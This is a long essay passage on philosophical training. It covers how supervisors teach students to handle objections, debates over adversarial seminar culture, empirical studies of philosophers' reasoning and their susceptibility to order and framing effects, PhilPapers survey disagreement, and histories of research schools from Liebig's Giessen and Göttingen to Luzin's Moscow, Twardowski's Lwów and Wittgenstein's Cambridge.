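A supervisor raises objections, as anyone in a seminar can, but also helps the student decide which ones deserve an answer, because a thesis that answered all of them would never end. The Oxford tutor's guide suggests that the most important objections also threaten similar positions, while a small change to the claim can often deal with the least important ones. Suppose someone objects to the argument about blame by pointing out that a man could pay a hypnotist to give him a belief. The student can write that nobody chooses a belief directly, without weakening the argument. The case of the villager is more serious, because it threatens any view on which blame requires choice. The guide says that the fundamental point of a position isn't always obvious, but that judgment about this improves with practice.

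Supervisors also teach students to state an opponent's view fairly. Daniel Dennett, following Anatol Rapoport, advised critics to restate a position so well that someone who holds it would thank them, then to mention points of agreement and anything they have learned, and only then to criticise. This saves work, because a student who refutes a weak version of a view will have to start again when someone defends a stronger one. A supervisor who knows the opponent's other papers can tell when a restatement leaves out the best argument.

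The student also has to know when to narrow a thesis. Narrowing can remove any counterexample, but after enough exclusions the thesis may become something no one would deny. A supervisor can ask whether there is a reason for the restriction apart from the objection. Excusing only people who had no chance to check their beliefs has such a reason, since they could not have done better. Excusing people for every belief except those about outsiders would only avoid the villager counterexample.

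### The dispute over adversarial philosophy

Some philosophers think their subject relies too heavily on objections. Janice Moulton's *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (2003, first published in 1983) describes an "Adversary Paradigm" in which philosophers treat attack by the strongest opponent as the best or only way to evaluate a claim. Moulton would accept this as one method among many, but she thinks it dominates the subject and leads philosophers to overlook reasoning that has some purpose other than defeating an opponent.

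Moulton argues that philosophical claims usually belong to a system of ideas, but debaters attack them one at a time. Debaters have to share some premises, so a critic must provisionally accept much of a system to attack one part of it. If the attack succeeds, the defender can patch the argument or rely on another argument for the same conclusion. Moulton also thinks the method makes sketchy theories too easy to defend. Philosophers who offer a few examples and promise the details later can dismiss each counterexample as something the finished theory will deal with.

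Moulton's best example is an argument she admires. In a 1971 argument about abortion, Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a talented violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. Thomson thinks they may disconnect themselves, even though the violinist is certainly a person. Moulton thinks no argument could be more effective against its target, but it shows only that a fetus being a person isn't enough to make abortion wrong. Someone deciding whether to have an abortion must also consider many other things, including her duties to other people and the situation a child would be born into. An analogy that included all the important features might just be another case of abortion.

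Moulton is right that a counterexample can eliminate an answer without supplying a better one. More than 60 years after Gettier's paper, philosophers agree much more about what knowledge isn't than about what it is. But she underestimates what people can learn from a series of counterexamples. By asking what Gettier's cases had in common, philosophers came to see that knowledge is incompatible with certain kinds of luck, which is a positive idea even without an agreed definition. A supervisor can also ask the questions she recommends, such as what premises would make an argument a good one and why it matters, before raising any objection.

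*The Adversarial Method* (2013), a blog post about her essay, links the practice to philosophy's reputation for being irrelevant to practical decisions, which people often have to make under uncertainty and with no opponent to defeat.

Heath defends the practice in *Adversarialism in Philosophy* (In Due Course). He argues that people look for evidence for their views and seldom ask what would prove them wrong. Medicine limits this bias with controlled studies and statistical checks by referees. Heath, whose wife is an academic surgeon, reports that surgeons ask gentle questions after a research talk, because they expect referees to catch the errors, and then condemn the work in the corridor. They ask harder questions when they review their hospital's treatment of patients, since nothing else would reveal the mistakes. Philosophers have no experiments to correct them, so he thinks they need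 colleagues who enjoy finding faults.

Heath once heard a colleague argue that Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, despite its wording, is really concerned with consequences, and offer a reading of this kind for each major right. Heath asked how anyone could write a right that would resist such a reading, and the colleague had never thought about it. Heath's question exposed a mistake the speaker had missed, but it was short and civil, so the example supports criticism without supporting hostility. Heath distinguishes being adversarial from being obnoxious, though he suspects that the practice attracts obnoxious people.

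Hostility may also do harm. Helen Beebee argued in 2013 that the aggressive manner of many philosophy seminars can put women off and isn't needed for rigorous criticism. Heath doubts that adversarial practices explain why philosophy has so few women, since law is adversarial too. Some of the best evidence on seminars comes from economics, where Pascaline Dupas and colleagues recorded the questions at hundreds of talks. They reported in 2021 that women received more questions than men, and that those questions were more likely to be patronising or hostile. Philosophy seminars may differ, but the finding shows that speakers in the same discipline can be questioned differently.

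David Chalmers compiled rules for philosophical discussion in 2014, with suggestions from other philosophers, according to Progressive Geographies' *Guidelines for Philosophical Discussion* (2014). Chalmers's *guidelines for respectful, constructive, and inclusive philosophical discussion* asks people to object to theses, not people, to leave open the possibility of a reply, and to stop pressing an objection before the speaker has to concede. Each person should ask one question at a time. The chair, not the speaker, should choose who asks next and give priority to people who haven't spoken. Chalmers admits to having broken most of the rules. The philosophy department at Rutgers includes them in its *Norms of Professional Conduct*. None of them prevents anyone from raising a fatal objection, and the rules about turns may bring in objections from people who would otherwise stay silent. Heath's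 worry about politeness is more practical. He teaches students to restate an opponent's view in their essays, but says that doing so after a talk takes too long and makes the speaker suspect a trap.

### Measured effects on undergraduates

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) tested a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton. The students read excerpts from professional philosophy papers, including Thomson's, and drew each argument as a tree, with reasons and objections branching from the claims they addressed. Premises that support a conclusion only in combination are grouped together, while independent reasons have separate branches. The premises of the argument about blame would be grouped, because an objection that defeated either one would defeat the argument. Students practised for at least ten hours a week and received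 individual comments on their work.

Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took the seminar. They and 56 other first-years answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of term. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions on average and the others by about 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. The seminar students started slightly behind, and after adjusting for this their advantage was 1.5 questions. Separately, a grader marked 15 essays by seminar students and 44 from a philosophy lecture course, without knowing which students had taken the seminar. The seminar students' essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher for structure, accuracy and understanding combined.

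These are large gains for one term, but Cullen and colleagues couldn't assign students to the seminar at random. They recruited the comparison group mainly from students who were interested in the seminar but didn't get a place, which makes the groups more alike. It is also unclear how much the diagrams contributed, because the comparison students didn't receive equally intensive teaching in analysing arguments without diagrams.

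Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, reviewed earlier research and found no strong evidence either way. For *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025), they obtained records of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors. They first confirmed that philosophy attracts students who already reason well with words. A student who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal part of the SAT, a college admission test, had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy.

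After adjusting for SAT scores, they found that philosophy majors averaged 573 out of 800 on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, compared with 540 for other students. On the LSAT they averaged 157 out of 180, compared with 155. These differences are 0.48 and 0.35 standard deviations, and philosophy ranked first among 57 majors on both tests. It ranked only 30th on the quantitative section of the GRE, where philosophy majors did no better than other students. In later cohorts, philosophy majors also rated themselves slightly higher on curiosity, rigour and open-mindedness, after adjustment for their self-ratings on entering college.

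The adjustment removes much of the selection effect, but perhaps not all of it. The SAT has no logical reasoning section, so philosophy may have attracted students who were already good at logic in ways their scores didn't show. Philosophy majors were also about three and a half times as likely as others to take the LSAT, and some may have spent years planning for law school. Prinzing and Vazquez found no sign that only the strongest philosophy students took the tests, though they couldn't check how much anyone had prepared.

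Both studies concern undergraduates, so they can't show how much a doctoral student gains from seminars, a supervisor's comments or the oral examination. The LSAT also uses multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer, about short arguments that someone else has written. Doctoral students have to find the weak points in their own arguments, and in a case like Henry's there may be no agreed answer to check against.

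## Whether philosophical training improves judgment

A student who has spent years answering objections will usually defend a thesis better than a beginner, but it is less clear that the thesis is more likely to be true. In mathematics, a well-defended thesis is likely to be true, because people agree on the starting points and a valid argument from them proves its conclusion. In philosophy, the starting points are often intuitions, immediate judgments about particular cases. Gettier's argument, for example, works only if Smith doesn't know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

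Objections make conclusions more accurate only if critics defeat arguments for false conclusions more often than arguments for true ones. Suppose critics examine 100 arguments for true conclusions and 100 for false ones. If they find a fatal fault in 40 of the first group and 80 of the second, 80 arguments survive, and three-quarters of those have true conclusions. If they find a fatal fault in 80 of each group, 40 arguments survive, and only half have true conclusions, the same proportion as before. The surviving arguments are harder to fault in both cases. Critics won't defeat arguments for false conclusions more often if those arguments rest on a false premise that seems true to all of them.

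### The expertise defence

In the early 2000s, experimental philosophers began to survey ordinary people about the cases that philosophers use in arguments. They found that the answers varied with things that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which the cases were presented. In what became known as the expertise defence, many philosophers replied that the participants were mostly undergraduates, and that philosophers' intuitions deserve more trust because of their training.

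Timothy Williamson, one of the best-known advocates of the view that philosophical training improves judgment, compares philosophy students to law students, who learn to apply general concepts to hypothetical cases with attention to detail. In a 2011 paper on the burden of proof, he describes philosophy as "a fairly normal academic discipline". Training usually makes people better at their discipline's characteristic tasks, so he thinks we should presume that philosophical training does too until there is evidence that it doesn't. He also rejects the complaint that something is "only an intuition". *Williamson on Intuitions* (2011) quotes a passage in which he compares this to complaining that something is only a judgment. Some judgments are bad, but we need a reason to doubt a particular one beyond the fact that it is a judgment.

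Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters*, had already questioned the presumption. The defence assumes that training protects philosophers from the mistakes undergraduates make, which is a factual claim that needs evidence. Weinberg and colleagues looked for that evidence in psychological research on expertise, and considered three things philosophers might have gained from training: better-organised concepts, command of established theories, and practical skill with hypothetical cases. They found no good reason to think that any of these protects philosophers from those mistakes.

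Philosophers get little of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider essential to skilled intuition. A chess player who misjudges a position may lose the game, but a philosopher who misjudges whether Henry knows he sees a barn in the fake-barn case finds out only whether colleagues agree. Lawyers are also an awkward comparison, since a court eventually rules on some of their cases, and its ruling helps determine what the law is.

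Each side told the other to produce the evidence. Sinnott-Armstrong argues in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy* that the obvious rules for assigning the burden of proof all fail, so it may be impossible to say which side was right. But several researchers have tested philosophers directly.

### The order of the trolley cases

In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to stop the boxcar is to push a heavy person into its path. Many people accept diverting the boxcar but condemn pushing the person.

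For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave the Push and Switch cases to roughly 300 philosophers and to larger groups of other academics and non-academics. People who saw Push first tended to condemn it and then judge Switch to match, while those who saw Switch first more often accepted it and then condemned Push. Among philosophers, 54% rated the two acts as morally equal when Switch came first, compared with 73% when Push came first. The figures for other academics were 55% and 71%. The 91 philosophers who had a doctorate and specialised or claimed competence in ethics were no less affected by the order, at 50% and 75%.

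The order of the cases also affected whether philosophers endorsed a general principle. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. This would explain why pushing is worse than diverting. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, compared with 46% after seeing Push first. When the order of another pair of cases favored the same answer, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. He suspects that the order influenced how some philosophers judged the cases, and that they then chose a principle to justify those judgments.

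Jeremy Pierce, a reader of Schwitzgebel's post, objected that working from cases to principles may be the right way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle reached this way could still be true, but that something the philosophers wouldn't accept as a reason had influenced their choice of it. His reply is a reason not to treat the endorsed principle as independent support for their verdicts on the cases, since both shifted together.

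Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tested whether reflection would make philosophers' judgments less sensitive to the order in which cases were presented. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had doctorates, and 921 academics from other fields. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to think of arguments on both sides and of other versions of the case. These participants took about twice as long as the rest to answer, but the order affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers who knew the trolley problem, those who claimed expertise on it, and those who said they already had a stable opinion.

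Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts as equal when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The order was random, so the gap suggests that at least 30% of these specialists would have answered differently in the other order, though this figure is rough because there were only 99 of them. Across the whole sample, order affected philosophers slightly less than other academics, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

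The result about double effect did not replicate. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine at nearly the same rate in either order, 59% and 62%. However, the new questionnaire differed from the old one in several ways, and too few participants were in comparable conditions for a fair retest. So it is reasonable to believe that order affects philosophers' verdicts on these cases, but much less certain that it affects their principles.

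The order in which examples enter a discipline might also affect its members' judgments. In a variant called Loop, the sidetrack curves back towards the five, who survive only because the boxcar hits the person on it. Philosophers tend to judge diverting the boxcar permissible, even though that person's death is the means of saving the others. Mike Otsuka, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, quoted his own 2008 suggestion that they judge it this way because Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced Loop alongside Switch. When he showed students in a lecture a Push-like case and then a looping one, most of those who gave an opinion by show of hands condemned the action in both. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong link between the order of the cases and the author's conclusion.

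### Wording and point of view

The 2015 study also tested whether describing the same outcomes in different words changed people's choices. Suppose a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme will certainly save 200, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. The same options can also be described as 600 people dying under the first programme and a three-in-four chance of all 800 dying under the second. When the description mentioned deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the second programme, compared with 32% when it mentioned people saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

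People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions are not equivalent and it could be rational to choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, because the effect of the wording shrank when participants answered a second question of the same type, even though the wording was just as ambiguous. Experts who knew this kind of puzzle would presumably also have realised that the numbers were exact.

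A smaller study seemed to show that philosophers have a bias of their own. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, used a story in which a visitor to a South American town can save 19 captives by shooting one. If the visitor refuses, soldiers will kill all 20. Some participants read that they were the visitor, and others that the visitor was Jim. Among 62 philosophers with doctorates, 36% said they would have a duty to shoot, but only 9% said Jim would. The 40 undergraduates showed the opposite pattern, as 19% said they would have a duty to shoot and 53% said Jim would. When 49 philosophers judged a trolley case, the results resembled those of the first group of philosophers, with 89% saying they could permissibly throw the switch and 64% saying someone else could.

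Later tests have not replicated this finding. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five effects, including this one, on moral philosophers and laypeople in a larger online experiment. They found no sign of this effect in either group, and another attempt to replicate it also failed.

Their other results were more favorable to philosophers than those of earlier work. In one case, Carl can lure a shark away from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more readily that Carl should do it when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. The wording had no significant effect on philosophers. The wording of a disease problem did influence philosophers, but less than it influenced laypeople. When a reader asked below the post whether these advantages would survive a correction for multiple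 comparisons, the reply was that only the one on the disease problem would.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found no such advantage on the disease problem. The comparison groups may explain part of the difference, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with academics who had graduate degrees, while Horvath and Wiegmann compared them with laypeople. Perhaps general education, or whatever gets people into graduate school, reduces the framing effect a little and philosophical training adds nothing. Horvath and Wiegmann think a defender of philosophical expertise might eventually show that it helps with particular biases in particular circumstances, but they point out that nobody can identify these by reflection alone.

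### Learning a skill or learning the answers

Experiments on qualified philosophers can't show what their training did, because the experiments don't test the same people before training. Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel followed philosophy undergraduates at the University of Warsaw for three and a half years and compared them with cognitive science students. Daily Nous summarises their findings in *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions*.

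The philosophy students took ethics in their second year. During and after that year, their answers changed on Thomson's violinist and on a case by Harry Frankfurt, in which someone acts freely without knowing that a hidden controller would have forced the same act. Their answers didn't change on the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives people any pleasant experiences they want. If the course had taught a general skill at judging moral cases, all three should have changed. Maćkiewicz and colleagues also found no persuasive evidence that what students learned carried over to cases they hadn't discussed in class. They think most of the changes happened because students had to learn the standard interpretation of certain cases and came to believe it.

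The study is limited because the cognitive science students also took some philosophy, and because a skill might develop only during a doctorate. But both teachers and students could easily mistake a shift in the students' verdicts toward the standard ones for better judgment.

In *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, Herman Cappelen denies that philosophers characteristically rely on intuitions as evidence, so he thinks this whole debate rests on a mistake. Gettier, for example, supported his verdict that Smith lacked knowledge by pointing out that Smith had based his belief on the coins in the wrong man's pocket. Philosophers do give reasons for their verdicts, and an experiment that records only the verdict leaves out part of their work. But someone still has to judge that basing a belief on the wrong man's coins prevents it from being knowledge, and there may be no further argument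 for that judgment.

### How much philosophers agree

If objections led philosophers towards the truth, their views should converge over time. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. In 2009, 931 of the 1,972 people in their target group replied, and in 2020, 1,785 of the 7,685 they invited did. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each view in 2020. The rest were undecided, rejected the question or gave another answer.

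| Question | Most common answer | Main rival |
|---|---|---|
| Do people have knowledge of a world outside their minds? | Yes, 80% | The world is itself mental, 7% |
| Does God exist? | No, 67% | Yes, 19% |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes, 62% | No, 26% |
| Could people have free will if earlier events determined everything they did? | Yes, 59% | No, but people do have free will, 19% |
| Should the bystander push someone in front of the trolley to save five? | No, 56% | Yes, 22% |
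| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 52% | No, 32% |

The disagreement in these figures limits how reliable philosophers can be. If the mind is physical, 32% of them are wrong about it, and if it isn't, 52% are. Someone who adopted a randomly chosen philosopher's view would therefore run a considerable risk of error. Philosophers' reliability is harder to judge from such figures where they agree, because they may share a mistake.

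Specialists don't always agree with the rest of the profession. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of all respondents. The specialists may know arguments that other philosophers have missed, but it is at least as likely that religious people are more inclined to take up the subject. The survey can't separate these explanations, so a student can't use it to decide whether to defer to the specialists.

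### Whether philosophy makes progress

In his 2015 essay "Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?", Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged less on the truth about the big questions than people in the hard sciences have. His main premise is that philosophers haven't converged closely on any answers, and he uses the 2009 survey as part of his evidence. If they don't agree, they can't have agreed on the truth. By contrast, mathematicians now accept solutions to many of the 23 open problems that David Hilbert listed in 1900.

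Chalmers thinks philosophers' arguments lead to more sophisticated disagreement, because someone who dislikes a conclusion can usually deny a premise without giving up too much else. He doesn't conclude that philosophers have wasted their time. Jon Williamson's *One Philosopher's Modus Ponens Is Another's Modus Tollens* discusses the same difficulty, which is that an argument can run in either direction. Suppose that if people know they have hands, they also know they aren't dreaming. One philosopher starts from the claim that people know they have hands and concludes that they know they aren't dreaming. A sceptic starts by denying that anyone knows they aren't dreaming and concludes that nobody knows they have hands. Both reason validly from the same conditional. Williamson suggests that an appeal to ordinary standards of what is reasonable may help in some disputes, by requiring more argument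 from the sceptic.

Philosophers accused of making little progress have replied that they rule out answers, as Gettier did, and that they draw useful distinctions. In the 1970s, for example, Saul Kripke separated what has to be true from what people can know without observation. On his view, water has to be H₂O, but chemists still had to discover that it was. Philosophers also point out, as Bertrand Russell did in 1912, that people stop calling a subject philosophy as soon as definite knowledge of it becomes possible. Physics and psychology, for instance, grew out of philosophy. Daniel Stoljar argued in 2017 that philosophers have solved many of the problems of the past, and that this is hard to see because new problems have taken over the old names.

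Chalmers rightly accepts that philosophy has made progress of these kinds. Someone who studies knowledge today can avoid mistakes that nobody had noticed in 1962. But ruling out a definition and drawing a distinction both show that philosophers are good at finding faults, which nobody in this debate denies. Psychology supports the defenders less than it seems to, since much of its progress came after psychologists began to run experiments. Stoljar's argument is the most direct challenge to Chalmers, but it depends on whether a modern question is new or an old one stated more carefully.

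### Finding faults and finding the truth

There is better evidence that philosophers are good at finding faults than that they are good at reaching the truth. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite two earlier studies. In 2010 Jonathan Livengood and colleagues found that philosophers did better than others on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of simple problems with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people think of ten cents as the price of the ball, but the answer is five. In 1991 Deanna Kuhn found that a very small group of philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups, including schoolteachers. These studies don't show how much of the advantage came from training, but they fit the reasoning gains that researchers have found among philosophy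 undergraduates.

Philosophers get quick feedback on some faults in their arguments. A student who uses "blame" in two senses will hear about it in the seminar and can usually see that the critic is right, but one who relies on a false premise that everyone accepts may never hear about it. Tobia and colleagues add that the accuracy of philosophers' moral intuitions is hard to measure, because there is no generally accepted way to test a moral claim and most methods that philosophers like already appeal to moral intuitions. The experiments look for inconsistency instead, which can show that some verdicts must be wrong, but consistent verdicts could be wrong too.

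The experiments also tested people answering a questionnaire alone, which isn't how philosophers usually reach conclusions. *Forming Impressions*, a series of blog posts, describes much of philosophy as people talking each other into what they consider better intuitions. A philosopher who saw Push first might persuade a colleague who saw Switch first that the cases are alike, or the other way round. None of these experiments tested how discussion affects the order effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback, and support from other people, may reduce bias more than solitary reflection does. But Schwitzgebel warns that even if philosophers' answers became stable, they might be wrong.

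A seminar leader could run a version of the experiment before the discussion by giving half the class Push first and the other half Switch first. In a large enough class, a clear difference between the halves would show that the order had affected some verdicts, but the students would still have to work out which verdict was right.

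## Research schools built around one teacher

If the order of two examples can change a philosopher's verdict, several years with one teacher may have a much larger effect. Some teachers have trained many students in one place, using the same methods on a shared set of problems. Historians call such a group a research school. It can train a generation of researchers quickly, but it may also teach them all the same mistakes.

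### What makes a research school

Historians worked out the idea by studying chemists. In the 1830s Justus von Liebig ran a teaching laboratory in the small German town of Giessen. He had designed a simple piece of glassware for measuring the carbon in a compound, so ordinary students could do analyses that had previously taxed the best chemists. Thousands of compounds were waiting, and Liebig edited a journal that could print the results. In 1972 the historian J. B. Morrell compared his laboratory with a less successful one in Glasgow. Servos (1993), in *Research Schools and Their Histories*, lists the conditions that came out of this work:

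- patrons, and a regular supply of new students
- plenty of problems that students can solve in a limited time by predictable methods
- a reliable way of reaching readers
- a leader who can point everyone in a profitable direction

Gerald Geison later defined a research school as a small group of mature scientists who work beside advanced students in one institution, on a fairly coherent programme. His definition emphasizes daily contact more than the earlier one did.

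Scientists once used "school" as an insult. Servos quotes an English chemist who said that Wilhelm Ostwald's followers treated unbelievers as "heretics worthy of the stake". August Kekulé, who turned down a post as Liebig's assistant, told his students to free themselves from the spirit of the school if they wanted to do original work. In 1972 the sociologist Diana Crane defined a school as a group that accepts its leader's ideas uncritically, and noted that such a group can avoid outside referees by founding its own journal. Later historians viewed schools more favorably, partly because so many eminent scientists had trained under other eminent scientists.

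It is less clear what the students learned. Servos suspects that technique was a small part of it, and that a good leader mainly showed students which problems mattered and gave them the enthusiasm to keep going. He also concedes the historian Kathryn Olesko's criticism that calling what they learned "tacit knowledge" can obscure the question instead of answering it.

The idea of a research school might not fit mathematicians, since they don't need a laboratory. Parshall (2004), in *Defining a Mathematical Research School*, used algebra at the University of Chicago between 1892 and 1945 as her case. The department's first head was Eliakim Hastings Moore (no relation to R. L. Moore, who studied there). He immediately hired Oskar Bolza and Heinrich Maschke, and the three men were the department's core until 1908, according to the University of Chicago Department of Mathematics' *Our History*.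 E. H. Moore ran his graduate classes somewhat like a laboratory. Students presented papers from journals, usually German ones, and tried to prove new theorems from them. One of his first students, Leonard Dickson, joined the staff and supervised Adrian Albert, who in turn became the leading algebraist at Chicago. E. H. Moore had moved on to analysis long before then, so the algebraists no longer depended on their founder.

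### Klein and Hilbert at Göttingen

Felix Klein came to Göttingen in 1886 with his best research behind him. His health had collapsed four years earlier while he was racing Henri Poincaré to develop a new theory of functions. At Göttingen he concentrated on building a department. He opened a reading room where students could take books from the shelves themselves, helped to run a leading journal, *Mathematische Annalen*, and cultivated an ally in the Prussian education ministry. In 1895 he recruited David Hilbert.

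Hilbert supplied the problems for the institution Klein had built. Max Dehn, one of Hilbert's recent students, solved one of the 23 problems on Hilbert's list in the year he announced it. Nearly 70 people took doctorates under Hilbert, and many more came from abroad to hear him. He discussed mathematics with students on long walks. Hermann Weyl, one of the best of them, later compared him to the Pied Piper.

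Hilbert's preference for stating axioms and seeing what follows from them spread furthest. Emmy Noether, whom he and Klein invited to Göttingen in 1915, reorganised algebra in this way and attracted her own circle of students. Bartel van der Waerden, who had attended her lectures, wrote a textbook that introduced the approach to people who had never been to Göttingen.

Weyl also tested how much disagreement Hilbert would tolerate. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer held that proving a mathematical object exists requires showing how to construct it, a standard that would have invalidated many of Hilbert's proofs. In 1921 Weyl publicly took Brouwer's side. Hilbert replied that the two men wanted to save mathematics by throwing out whatever gave them trouble. Weyl already had a chair in Zurich, so his livelihood didn't depend on Hilbert's approval, and in 1930 he returned to Göttingen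 as Hilbert's successor. But Hilbert forced Brouwer off the editorial board of *Mathematische Annalen* in 1928, after a quarrel over German politics and personal grievances as well as mathematics.

A student at Göttingen could also disagree with one professor and work with another. Klein trusted geometric intuition and cared about engineering, while Hilbert wanted everything derived from axioms, and neither could make the whole department agree with him. The Nazi government destroyed the school in 1933 by driving out Noether and other Jewish mathematicians. Economists have since used those dismissals to measure how much a supervisor matters.

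### Luzin's group in Moscow

Nikolai Luzin returned to Moscow in 1914 after several years in Göttingen and Paris. He taught the theory of sets and functions of real numbers, a young subject in which a student could reach open questions without much reading. During lectures he would get stuck at the board and ask the class to help, and some students suspected he did it on purpose. Afterwards students walked him home, still arguing. They nicknamed their group Lusitania.

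Many of Luzin's problems concerned Borel sets, the sets that can be built from intervals by repeatedly combining sequences of sets and taking whatever lies outside a set. In 1905 the French mathematician Henri Lebesgue had stated that the shadow a Borel set in the plane casts on a line is also a Borel set. In 1916 Mikhail Suslin, a student in his early twenties, found a mistake in Lebesgue's reasoning. Lebesgue had in effect assumed that the shadow of an overlap is the overlap of the shadows. But if one horizontal segment lies directly above another of equal length, their shadows coincide even though the segments don't overlap. Suslin went on to show that Lebesgue's conclusion was also false, which opened up a new area of research. Wacław Sierpiński, a Polish mathematician who was in the room when Suslin told Luzin, recalled that Luzin took the claim seriously at once, although a student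 was correcting one of the most eminent mathematicians in Europe.

Luzin was less successful with Pavel Alexandrov. Luzin first gave him a problem well suited to a beginner, whether every uncountable Borel set has as many points as the whole line, and Alexandrov, then 19, proved that it does. Luzin next gave him the continuum hypothesis, which makes the same claim about every uncountable set of real numbers. Logicians later showed that the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute it, so Alexandrov could not have settled it. He got nowhere, decided that he was no mathematician, and went to work in a provincial theatre. He returned to mathematics after a couple of years.

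During the 1920s Luzin's best students left his subject. Alexandrov and Pavel Urysohn turned to topology, and Andrei Kolmogorov and Aleksandr Khinchin turned to probability, which Kolmogorov rebuilt on the measure theory he had learned in Luzin's circle. Luzin resented some of these departures, and his relations with several former students became bitter.

In July 1936 *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, called Luzin an enemy in a Soviet mask. It accused him of publishing his best work abroad, praising worthless papers, and stealing results from Suslin and another student, Pyotr Novikov. The Academy of Sciences held hearings, where Alexandrov, Kolmogorov, Khinchin and Lazar Lyusternik spoke against their former teacher. Luzin lost most of his influence but kept his Academy membership and his freedom, unlike many people accused in *Pravda* that year. The Russian Academy formally withdrew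 its condemnation in 2012.

We can't tell from the transcripts how far Luzin's students acted from conviction. They had real complaints about credit, but they also had reason to be afraid, because Luzin's teacher, Dmitri Egorov, had died in 1931 after the secret police arrested him. Without the Party's involvement, the quarrel might have remained an ordinary one between a possessive supervisor and students who had outgrown him.

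### Twardowski in Lwów

Kazimierz Twardowski, who had trained in Vienna under Franz Brentano, became a professor of philosophy in Lwów (now Lviv, Ukraine) in 1895. He found little organised philosophy there. He gave popular lectures, founded a society and later a journal, and ran a seminar in which students had to earn a place. The seminar had its own library, where members could work all day. He published relatively little because teaching took up most of his time.

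Twardowski taught his students to say exactly what they were claiming before they argued for it. He did this himself in a 1900 paper, where he argued against the view that truth is relative because "It is raining" may be true today and false tomorrow. He replied that the sentence leaves out the time and place. Somebody who says it on a hill in Lwów at noon on a certain day means that it is raining there and then, and if that is true, it doesn't become false when the weather improves. The same words can express different judgments on different days, but each judgment is permanently true or false. In a later essay on philosophical style, he argued that people who write obscurely are usually thinking obscurely, so readers needn't spend much effort guessing what they mean.

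Twardowski's students applied the method to his own conclusion. In 1913 Tadeusz Kotarbiński argued that a statement about an undecided future event isn't yet true or false. Another student, Stanisław Leśniewski, persuaded him that such a statement has always been one or the other. A third, Jan Łukasiewicz, agreed with Kotarbiński's original view, and in 1920 he published a logic with three truth values instead of two. Twardowski disliked some of his logicians' work, and in 1921 he published a warning against people who trust symbols more than the things they stand for, which could be read as applying to them. None of his students had to leave the school for disagreeing with him. Roman Ingarden, who preferred Edmund Husserl's phenomenology, went to Göttingen to study it and later came back to teach in Lwów.

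Historians usually describe Twardowski's school as having a shared standard of clarity but no shared doctrine. That is mostly fair, but a standard of clarity also excludes people. A student who thought that the deepest philosophical truths resist plain statement would have had a hard time in the seminar, because Twardowski would probably have treated any obscurity as a fault in the student's writing.

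Łukasiewicz and Leśniewski took the method to Warsaw, where they worked with mathematicians and trained Alfred Tarski, whose definition of truth is one of the best-known results in twentieth-century logic. Twardowski died in 1938, the year before Germany and the Soviet Union invaded Poland. Some members of the school were murdered and others went into exile. After the war Lwów was in the Soviet Union and the Polish philosophers had to start again elsewhere, but Kotarbiński and others kept teaching in much the same way.

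### Wittgenstein at Cambridge

Ludwig Wittgenstein returned to Cambridge in 1929 and taught there, with interruptions, until 1947. He lectured without notes, often in his own rooms at Trinity College, to a small group who brought in chairs from the landing. He tried to think through a problem in front of them, with long silences, and sometimes cursed his own stupidity. He expected anyone who came to keep coming.

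Wittgenstein published almost nothing after 1929, so students had few ways to learn his new ideas except by attending his classes. He dictated two sets of notes to pupils in the mid-1930s, and typed copies passed from hand to hand. The people who attended were unusually important because nobody else could check their account of what he thought.

Some of Wittgenstein's pupils picked up more than his ideas. Georg Henrik von Wright, a pupil who later held his chair, wrote that it was almost impossible to learn from Wittgenstein without adopting his expressions, tone of voice and gestures. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle recalled visiting a Cambridge philosophy club where the audience jeered when he mentioned any philosopher other than Wittgenstein. Polanyi would have expected some of this, but mannerisms such as clutching his head were easier to copy than his skill at finding good examples.

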